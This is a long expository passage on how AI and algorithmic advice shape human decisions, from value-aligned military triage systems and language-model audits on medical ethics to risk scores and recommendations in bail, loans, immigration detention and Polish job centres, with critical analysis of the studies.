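- Personal safety is how far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
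- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Researchers measure a medic's profile by presenting difficult cases and recording the medic's choices. The cases have to be built so that each answer reveals something about the medic. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, labels every answer in its triage dataset as showing a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. A medic who repeatedly treats victims before attackers is rated high on merit focus.

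The company Kitware built one of the systems that then imitate the medic. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each action expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation selects the action closest to the medic's profile. Suppose a medic has a merit focus of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the language model rates treating an attacker first at 0.1 and treating the victim first at 0.9. The distances from the medic's profile are 0.7 and 0.1, so the system selects treating the victim first.

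Giving weight to moral desert can override medical need. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software for aligning language models with such attributes. In one of its cases, a thief was more seriously injured than the person who had tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted system recommended treating the thief first because of the injuries. When prompted to give high importance to moral desert, it recommended treating the other person first and cited their greater "moral merit". The facts were the same in both runs, so only the value weight could have changed the recommendation.

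McVay and colleagues tested whether medical staff trust a system more when it shares their priorities. The 64 participants came from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and most were combat medics. The researchers measured each person's profile, then showed them decisions from a system aligned with them, a misaligned system and an unadjusted baseline. Participants rated their trust in each and chose which they would rather delegate to.

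Trust correlated only weakly with alignment, at 0.22 when the systems were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. Alignment had a clearer effect on delegation. A one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system over the baseline by 2.75, which would turn an even chance into 73%. Participants who delegated chose the aligned system in 85% of forced choices. Kitware gives 85% as the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%. But the 85% result covers only participants who delegated, so it doesn't measure how many medics would hand over decisions at all.

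The profiles seem to capture more than how people answer test questions. McVay and colleagues report that the profiles also predicted what people did in virtual-reality emergencies, including the order in which they treated casualties.

British and American researchers ran related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl, the British defence laboratory that led the work, reported in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) that these trials also covered patients' expected length and quality of life. Participants reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This removes one source of bias, since people may trust a decision less, or more, because a machine made it. Dstl gave no results, and Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that the analysis was still under way.

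The American study measured trust and delegation, and Dstl describes the same aims for the British trials. Neither account covers whether the medics' own values changed. An aligned system mostly recommends what the medic would have done anyway, but that agreement could make a medic more certain of a priority they had held loosely, such as favouring their own unit. This is one of the worries about personalised moral advisers. Weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice matches the person's first answer, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers could instead test whether agreement has this effect by measuring the medics' profiles again after they had worked with an aligned system. Doing the same with a misaligned system would test for persuasion.

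### Language models as judges of who gets a kidney

Most people who ask an AI for advice use a general language model that isn't tailored to them. Researchers have started to audit these models by giving them the same moral choices that human participants have faced.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, they took 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents from an earlier survey of people, and gave each model the whole set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the public in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also tended to favour the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with the public when dependents were the only difference, but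 not when age or drinking differed too.

The models were also much more uniform than people. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers added an option such as flipping a coin, the models rarely took it, though people often can't decide. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to the public and made them express more indecision, but not in the same pattern as people. A doctor who asks one of these models about a contested case would therefore get a firm answer, with no sign that many people would have chosen the other patient.

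Three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), found almost the reverse when they asked about blame in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each case had two patients who needed the same treatment, one of whom had harmed their own health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. People's average rating of that patient's responsibility for the behaviour was 4.42 out of 5, and the models' average was 4.43. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models' answers usually allocated it at random and described allocation based on behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning, if anything, made random allocation more common.

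Models favoured lighter drinkers and avoided coin flips in one study, but refused to penalise drinkers and preferred random allocation in the other. Some of the models differed, which may explain the results, but so did the questions. Dickerson and colleagues listed drinking as one feature in a short profile, where a model could treat it as a sign of how well the transplant would go. Hosseini and colleagues described a patient who lost the treatment because of the behaviour, then asked directly about responsibility and fairness. A doctor's wording could therefore affect which moral view a model gives, even if the doctor does not mean to ask a moral question.

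### Language models compared with doctors

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas. Its co-authors include Isaac Kohane of Harvard, whose Human Values Project studies the values expressed by medical AI. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options that favour different principles of medical ethics. The four principles are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the patient and others). In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The researchers labelled the hold as serving beneficence and nonmaleficence but violating autonomy and justice.

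These labels let the researchers estimate how much each principle affected a model's or physician's choices. They fitted a weight for each principle and converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. For the physicians as a group, autonomy's share was 43.7%. Eight of the models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were further from the physicians' group priorities than 95% of individual physicians were, and their shares for autonomy were only 6% to 13%.

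These shares depend on how the cases were labelled, so they are less exact than they look. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the same three models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro) still differed most from the physicians. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. It is fairly safe to conclude that some models have priorities that would be unusual for a doctor, but their exact priorities are less certain. The physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so another group might have given a different benchmark.

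The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. On a measure where 0 means identical priorities, the average difference was 0.100 between two models and 0.114 between two physicians, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But each model gave very consistent answers when asked about the same case repeatedly. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians were often divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A model's answers varied no more in those cases than in the ones where physicians agreed.

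Chandak and colleagues therefore warn that if a hospital system adopts one model, the same priorities could affect every patient, even if the models on the market vary widely. By contrast, patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities and can ask for a second opinion. Using several models together would expose users to more views, but someone would still have to decide which models to include and how to combine their answers.

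The models' written explanations may make this harder to notice. On average, a response mentioned 86% of the principles at stake in a case, counting both sides equally, before recommending one option. A single response would look like a careful weighing of the arguments. Readers would have to ask again, or ask about other cases, to learn that the models keep favouring the same considerations.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which Kohane also co-wrote, found much less variety. Across 208 cases involving rare diseases, all 11 models favoured justice over the other three principles. They usually interpreted justice as dividing resources equally, rather than giving more to patients in greater need. Equal shares work against patients whose treatment is unusually expensive, such as a gene therapy that costs over $2 million a dose, however ill they are.

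The cases themselves may explain part of this agreement. A committee was the decision-maker in about 60% of the cases that specified one, and committees often have to divide a budget. Zhao and colleagues found that the models favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but moved towards beneficence when a medical team was deciding and towards autonomy when the patient was. They identified the decision-maker from the text of finished cases, so the cases may have differed in other ways too. If the role itself explains the difference, the same model could give a doctor and a hospital committee different recommendations about the same patient.

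## How a risk score changes the weight people give to risk

Even without a recommendation, a risk score could lead judges to give more weight to risk. In 2018 more than 100 American civil rights and social justice organisations warned that the emphasis on risk in pretrial tools would lead judges to treat defendants more harshly. In psychologists' terms, the score makes risk more salient, meaning that it draws more of the judge's attention. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people, including some who work in finance, became less willing to take risks after being prompted to think about risk. Their own experiment was the first direct test of whether a risk score changes how people factor risk into their decisions.

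### The experiment on bail and home loans

In May 2020 Green and Chen recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The analysis covers 2,140 of them, about half of whom dealt with bail cases and the rest with applications for government home-improvement loans. The loans involve a similar conflict of aims, because the government wants its money back but runs such programmes to help people who can't get affordable bank loans.

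The researchers built both scores from the records of 47,141 released defendants and 45,218 loans. The bail score had an AUC of 0.67, about as accurate as the tools courts use, and the loan score had an AUC of 0.69. The bail score estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and the loan score estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Both were percentages rounded to the nearest ten, and neither recommended a decision. Participants read short profiles of real defendants or borrowers, and a randomly chosen half also saw the score.

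Three-quarters of the participants then made decisions on 30 cases each. The others estimated the risk in 40 cases each and earned a bonus for accuracy. Green and Chen kept these tasks separate so that asking for an estimate would not draw the decision-makers' attention to risk. They matched each decision with the average risk estimate for the same case from about 18 other participants who had worked under the same condition, either with or without the score.

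They then fitted this equation, shown here for bail:

log odds of detention = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score

The odds are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, so a 75% chance of detention means odds of 3. "Risk" is the average estimate in units of ten percentage points, and "score" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. a and b describe how people without a score turn risk into decisions. Seeing a score changes the log odds at zero risk by c, and changes the effect of each extra ten points of risk by d. The full model also accounts for differences in how strict participants are, cases that look worse than their risk suggests, and changes as people work through the task.

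If a score changes only people's estimates of risk, c and d should both be zero. Two defendants whom people see as equally risky would then have the same chance of detention, whether or not they had seen a score.

### More sensitive to risk in bail, more cautious with loans

In the bail cases, the score slightly lowered the average estimate of risk, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The score had a larger effect on how strongly detention depended on perceived risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants with the score were therefore more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous.

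In the loan cases the average estimate fell much further, from 38.5% to 24.3%, which was closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who had defaulted. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although it should have fallen along with the estimates. According to the regression, the score multiplied the odds of rejection by 2.09 for applicants with the same perceived risk.

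The fitted equation gives these chances for a typical participant and case:

| Perceived risk | Detention without score | Detention with score | Rejection without score | Rejection with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

The coefficients show how the two effects cancelled out in the loan cases. Without the score, an applicant at the average perceived risk of 38.5% had log odds of rejection of −4.15 + 0.60 × 3.85 = −1.84, or a 14% chance. With the score, average perceived risk was only 24.3%, but the log odds were −3.41 + 0.65 × 2.43 = −1.83, again a 14% chance. If participants had still weighed risk as they did without the score, an applicant at 24.3% would have had about a 6% chance of rejection.

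Green and Chen used simulations to estimate how these changes would affect a larger group of about 4,000 defendants and 4,000 loan applicants. If the bail score had changed only people's estimates of risk, the detention rate would have been 5.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The change in how people weighed risk widened that gap by 1.9 points, to 7.5, even though it reduced detention for both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. For loans, better estimates alone would have cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%, but it rose to 23.2% because people also became more cautious. The extra caution therefore added 8.3 percentage points, or 83 rejections for every 1,000 applicants.

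Participants did not report any such change in their priorities. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four aims that a judge or loan officer might have. In bail cases, participants without a score gave an average of 30.9 points to keeping dangerous people locked up and 25.8 to the defendant's freedom. Those with a score gave 29.9 and 26.7. In loan cases, participants without a score gave 41.0 points to the likelihood of repayment, and those with one gave 39.3. All these differences could be due to chance. When asked directly, people who had seen a score supported basing decisions on risk slightly less than the others did.

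Green and Chen take this to mean that participants did not notice how the score affected them. But the participants may have been right about their own values, in which case something else produced the regression results.

### Whether values had to change

The bail result could have happened without anyone changing their values. Suppose every participant detains any defendant whose risk they estimate at above 45%. Without a score, five people estimate one defendant's risk at 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The average is 60%, and four of the five detain the defendant. They estimate another defendant's risk at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is 30%, and one of the five detains the defendant.

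Now suppose a score leaves the average risk estimate for each defendant unchanged but brings every person's estimate within five points of that average. All five people now detain the first defendant, whose average is 60%, and none detains the second, whose average is 30%. The detention rate has risen from 80% to 100% for the first and fallen from 20% to 0% for the second. A regression on average estimates would make people look more sensitive to risk, although nobody's threshold had changed.

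The bail coefficients fit this explanation closely. When estimates become more alike, the curve should get steeper around the point where detention and release are equally likely, but that point should barely move. Participants reached it at a perceived risk of 46% without the score (2.74 / 0.60 = 4.6 units) and 45% with it (3.88 / 0.87 = 4.5 units). If participants had come to care more about safety relative to liberty, the threshold model would predict a clear fall in this percentage.

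It is unknown whether the score made people's estimates more alike. Estimates of the same case had an average standard deviation of about 22 points, so a score could have reduced the spread considerably, but Green and Chen give this figure only for the groups with and without a score combined. They also found that the score moved estimates closer to its predictions, which would usually bring the estimates closer to one another. Reporting the spread for each group separately would be a simple way to test this.

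Green and Chen consider several rival explanations in an appendix, but not this one. The nearest is that a score makes people more confident in their estimates, so they act on them more firmly. They accept that this would produce the bail pattern, but reject it partly because participants with a score did not report more confidence, and partly because it cannot explain why rejections rose in the loan cases even when risk seemed close to zero. The confidence reports don't count against the explanation from similar estimates, since people can agree more without feeling surer. The loan result would count against that explanation only if the score worked the same way in both settings. Green and Chen suggest it may not have, because people probably think about risk in bail cases anyway but are less likely to do so when the government is lending to poor households.

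They also argue that greater confidence would have the same effect as greater salience, since more cases would be decided on risk either way. The effect on defendants would be the same, and a legislature might object whatever the cause. But deciding more cases on risk would not mean that anyone had changed their mind about how much liberty is worth.

The odds of rejecting a loan roughly doubled, and this cannot be explained by participants' risk estimates becoming more similar. Nearly all the applicants had a perceived risk well below the level at which participants were as likely to reject as to approve. For these applicants, closer agreement should have led to fewer rejections, because fewer participants would have had an unusually high estimate. The level at which rejection and approval were equally likely also fell, from a perceived risk of about 69% to about 53%, as would be expected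 if people had become less willing to risk a default for the sake of the loan's benefits.

The loan result has a different weakness. It uses one group's estimates to represent another group's beliefs. People who rarely think about default rates might write down 40% for an applicant who seems fairly safe. A score of 20% would correct the number they write without making the applicant seem any safer. The decision-makers' choices barely changed, as we would expect if their impressions barely changed. The regression would still show more caution in that case, because it assigns them the other group's lower estimates.

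*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people gave either probabilities or yes-or-no answers. On a common scale of payoffs, they did better when they gave probabilities. People may therefore use a risk score differently when they have to give a probability than when they have to make a yes-or-no choice.

Green and Chen reply that the score would have had to push the two groups in opposite directions. Among applicants whose estimated risk fell when the score was shown, 48% were rejected at least as often with the score as without it, and it is hard to see why a score would make them look safer to one group and more dangerous to the other. But chance would also produce a figure near half if the score had no effect on the decision-makers. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and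 40 without, so many rejection rates would have risen or fallen by several points through luck. A better reply is that rejections followed the estimates to some extent, since applicants whose estimated risk fell most tended to do better than the others. The decision-makers must have used the score somewhat, though perhaps less than the people making estimates did.

The loan cases are therefore better evidence than the bail cases that a risk score changes the weight people give to risk, but they are not conclusive. Asking decision-makers for their own estimates after they had finished deciding would help, since the question could no longer influence their choices. However, they might adjust their estimates to justify what they had done.

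The bail results look reliable. Before the main experiment, Green and Chen repeated a smaller trial from December 2019 to check whether the pandemic had changed how people behaved. The detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two trials. It is less clear what caused the pattern and whether judges would show it too.

### Law students and judges passing sentence

Two earlier experiments involved people with legal training. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, asked 83 law students to sentence two fictional men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a married, middle-aged executive who had replaced his employer's jewels with fakes over time to pay for his daughters' education. William was 21, unemployed and an alcoholic, and had grabbed the jewellery from an open display case on impulse.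 The cases gave students reason to punish Robert more if they cared most about blame, and William more if they cared most about future crime.

All the students read these facts, but about half also read a score that rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk". The score changed which man got the longer sentence:

| | Robert's longer | The same | William's longer |
|---|---|---|---|
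| Without the score (43 students) | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| With the score (40 students) | 8 | 9 | 23 |

William's sentence rose and Robert's fell, a relative change of about 1.7 years in an experiment where the average sentence was five years. Starr thinks the score led at least some students to give more weight to the risk of reoffending. But she did not ask them to estimate that risk, so they may instead have learned from the score that a man like William was more likely to reoffend than they had thought.

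Starr also suggests that a score may remind judges that the state expects them to base punishment on risk. Her students could choose any sentence from zero to 20 years and had no instructions about the purpose of punishment, so they may have taken the score as a hint to base the sentence on risk. If so, they were complying with what they thought was expected, even if their priorities appeared to change.

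Giving more weight to the score also doesn't necessarily mean giving more weight to preventing crime. Starr points out that these tools estimate who is likely to reoffend, not how much a longer sentence would reduce offending. She cites research by Ilyana Kuziemko in which longer sentences deterred older offenders much more than younger ones, although the tools treat youth as a risk factor. A judge who wanted to prevent as much crime as possible might sometimes have to go against the score.

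The experiment with 340 American judges is harder to explain by estimates alone. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each judge one version of a drug case. The defendant was either a casual building labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the resulting chances of a jail or prison sentence:

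| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With the assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that poverty may make a defendant seem less to blame for the crime but also more likely to commit another. If the assessment made judges think more about risk and less about blame, poverty would become a reason for a harsher sentence instead of a more lenient one.

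A change in weights alone could change which of two men a judge punishes more severely. Suppose a judge rates the poorer of two men 4 out of 10 for blame and 6 for risk, and the better-off man 6 for blame and 4 for risk. With a weight of 0.6 on blame and 0.4 on risk, the poorer man's total is 4.8 and the other man's is 5.2. If the risk assessment makes the judge swap the weights, the totals become 5.2 and 4.8. The judge now punishes the poorer man more severely, even though the ratings of both men are the same as before.

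If the score had only corrected the judges' estimates of risk, it would probably have had a different effect. If judges already thought the poorer man more dangerous, learning that both men had the same score should have brought their estimates closer together. But Skeem and colleagues did not measure those estimates. They suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a sign of greater danger in the poorer man. In that case, the score would have changed the judges' beliefs about risk as well as the weight they gave it.

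The researchers also warn that their experiment may exaggerate the effect. They chose a case in which either probation or imprisonment was reasonable, and judges in real courtrooms have much more information about the defendant.

### Later experiments with court staff

Experiments published since then have tested more professionals, but they compare one score with another rather than with no score. They can show how people use the information in a score, but not whether having a score makes people give more weight to risk.

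McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 people who work in American youth justice, most of them probation officers, the case of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The file listed his risk as low, moderate, high or very high. The rating had no clear overall effect on whether they would send him to live away from home. But people who saw a higher rating tended to estimate a higher chance of reoffending, and those with higher estimates were more likely to send him away.

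This supports the idea that people act on their own interpretation of a score. If one officer takes "high risk" to mean 40% and another takes it to mean 80%, they can respond differently to the same label even if they share the same values. The results are less certain than the sample size suggests, because McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed checks on the details of the case. Participants who saw the label "very high" were especially likely to get the risk level wrong or skip the question, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group.

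Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) challenged the salience explanation more directly in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*. They gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts a score worded either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. If drawing attention to danger makes people more cautious, the failure wording should have led to stricter recommendations. They found no such difference, nor any difference between scores given as percentages and scores given as frequencies, such as 3 in 10. This only partly tests the explanation, since both wordings drew attention to risk.

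The score's effect did differ by the defendant's race. Participants were more likely to attach conditions to a white defendant's release when the score was high than when it was low, but the score made no clear difference for Black defendants. So the same professionals may give a score more weight for some defendants than for others, which a single average weight for risk would not show.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions in real courts. This makes large, general increases in severity unlikely, but it does not rule out a change in what judges weigh. Among the 340 judges, the assessment raised the poorer defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the better-off defendant's by about the same amount, so the average across the two stayed at 53%.

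## How a recommendation changes the cost of deciding otherwise

Green and Chen's participants saw a score without a recommendation, and nobody would blame them if a defendant they released went on to offend. A judge has to consider how newspapers, colleagues and often voters will react. A recommendation can change how much blame the judge expects after a mistake. This may change the decision even if the judge's estimate of the risk and view of what is right stay the same.

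### Blame in the threshold model

The judge in the earlier example put the harm of misconduct at 10 and the harm of detention at 4, and so detained anyone whose risk was above 4 / 10 = 0.40. Suppose this judge also expects blame if a released defendant offends, and minds it as much as another 6 units of harm. The threshold falls to 4 / (10 + 6) = 0.25. The judge now detains a defendant whose risk is 0.28, whom they would otherwise have released.

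If the judge then receives a recommendation to release, some of the blame for a bad outcome will go to whoever wrote it. If the recommendation halves the judge's blame, the threshold rises to 4 / 13 = 0.31 and the judge releases the defendant. Releasing the defendant against a recommendation to detain might instead raise the blame from 6 to 10, which would lower the threshold to 0.20.

| | Harm of misconduct | Blame | Harm of detention | Threshold | Defendant at 0.28 |
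|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | release |
| Blame, no recommendation | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | detain |
| Recommendation to release | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | release |
| Recommendation to detain | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.20 | detain |

The judge's moral view throughout is that the threshold should be 0.40. The recommendation to release therefore brings the judge's decisions closer to that view, and the recommendation to detain moves them further from it. People who comply with advice are sometimes doing what they already thought was right, because the advice protects them from blame.

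McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a formal model of this kind. In their version, a decision-maker pays an extra penalty for going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. When the recommendation is to detain, the threshold is

needless detention / (needless detention + mistaken release + extra penalty).

In the example, a needless detention counts as a loss of 4. A mistaken release counts as a loss of 12, which is 16 for misconduct and blame minus the loss of 4 that detention would have caused anyway. An extra penalty of 4 makes the threshold 4 / 20, or 0.20, as in the table.

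An institution may impose the penalty, for example by auditing everyone who departs from the advice. The penalty may also be psychological. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people count losses from the recommendation. A judge might then feel worse about a mistake made against advice even if nobody else found out, so keeping decisions private would not remove the whole effect.

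Either kind of penalty discourages people from acting on information the algorithm lacks. A judge who learns something reassuring about a defendant in the courtroom may still detain them because the algorithm recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that designers can reduce this problem by less often giving the recommendation that carries a penalty if overruled, or by giving none when the algorithm is unsure.

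They describe all this as a change in preferences. Economists use that word for anything that makes a person choose one option over another, including fear of a scandal, so a person's preferences can change without their moral judgement changing.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release without money bail

Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when the state added recommendations in 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change as a natural experiment.

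Kentucky's score came from a list of yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the number of points.

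From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The calculation of the risk score did not change.

The legislature was asking judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only about a third of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only risk scores below 4 points, instead of all those below 14.

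Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% from the earlier rate of 31%.

A closer comparison is between defendants who scored 13 and those who scored 14, who are almost equally risky. Even before the law, judges were an estimated 6.5 percentage points more likely to release defendants without money bail if they scored 13 rather than 14, partly because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Judges released defendants without money bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, and the 6.2-point increase in the gap is about 40% of that rate.

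The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), gave 50% for these marginal cases, and that figure still appears in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works.

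Albright also looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk-score points. Judges could hardly have learned anything from being told that these people were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These figures describe the judge's first decision about bail, not how many people stayed in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that this reform and one in Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates.

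### Whether Kentucky's judges were avoiding blame

Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge who asks for no money looks wrong if the defendant offends. A judge who asks for money and releases a defendant who pays looks right if that defendant offends. If the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe, though the judge still bears some cost for the detention. The judge therefore asks for money when

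chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detention.

With the new recommendations, judges became more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants but not high-risk ones. Judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendations should have had no effect if they only informed judges about risk. The pattern would be expected if the recommendations reduced the consequences for judges of a visible mistake. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

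This is good evidence that the recommendations did not work only by improving predictions. It is weaker evidence that they worked by reducing blame, because other explanations would produce the same pattern. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature's policy whether or not anyone would blame them. Judges may also have concluded from the law that jailing people who can't pay is worse than they had thought. In the threshold model, raising the harm of detention from 4 to 4.9 moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.31, just as halving the blame does.

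The high-risk cases help test whether judges were persuaded. A judge who had come to care more about liberty in general should have become more lenient towards defendants with 14 points as well as those with 13. But judges released defendants with scores of 14 and above without money bail at nearly the same rate before and after the law. A general change in judges' values therefore looks unlikely, unless they took the law's omission of high-risk defendants as a hint to be strict with them.

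It is harder to tell whether judges were avoiding blame or obeying the law. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which could be an excuse or an accurate account of their legal duty. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Obeying the law explains the misdemeanour cases at least as well as avoiding blame does, since a judge would seem to need little protection from blame for releasing someone with no record who faces a minor charge.

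Elections provide a better test, because a judge's legal duties do not change as a vote approaches. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct hardly changed. A lasting change in moral views would not have disappeared so quickly, so this looks like compliance under public pressure. The finding doesn't establish what influenced the judges in Kentucky, where the recommendation was to release.

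### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool when officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants. The tool could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The Department of Homeland Security said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order on border security, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

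Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the software changed. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5% of all decisions. The executive order was already in force, so the software change probably caused the sudden drop. The tool now recommended detention for many people who would previously have received a different recommendation, but officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. When officers did order a release against the tool's recommendation, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

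Before the change, the officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Automation bias alone would have led them to accept both kinds. Hausman suggests that their reluctance to override detention may reflect their lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. They may also have held stricter views than the tool's designers, in which case a recommendation to detain let them do what they preferred.

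The predictions had stayed the same in Kentucky, but ICE changed its tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. Some officers may have detained more people because they believed more of them would abscond.

Later scrutiny also gave supervisors a reason to be careful about release. HSToday reported on an audit which found that supervisors had not sufficiently justified release against the tool's advice in 71% of sampled cases. Such audits are one of the institutional penalties in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. In those cases, supervisors still approved release without adequate explanation, so the penalty was not always strong enough to stop them.

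### Polish job centres and the written justification

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. Software calculated each person's profile from their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people fell into the lowest profile, which shut them out of most programmes. Staff could change the result, but in early ministry figures they did so in only 0.58% of cases, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

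The design made changing a profile more work than accepting it. Staff had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, so even a short justification would have taken up much of one. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff left profiles unchanged mainly because they were short of time, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

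A judge who expects blame faces it only if the defendant offends, but a counsellor who has to write a justification must make that effort for every change, even when the new profile is clearly right. The counsellor will therefore correct only errors that seem large enough to be worth the effort. Judges in Kentucky were also asked for a reason, but a few spoken words were enough.

Few of these counsellors seem to have deferred to the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. The government later decided to abolish it, after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the system used.

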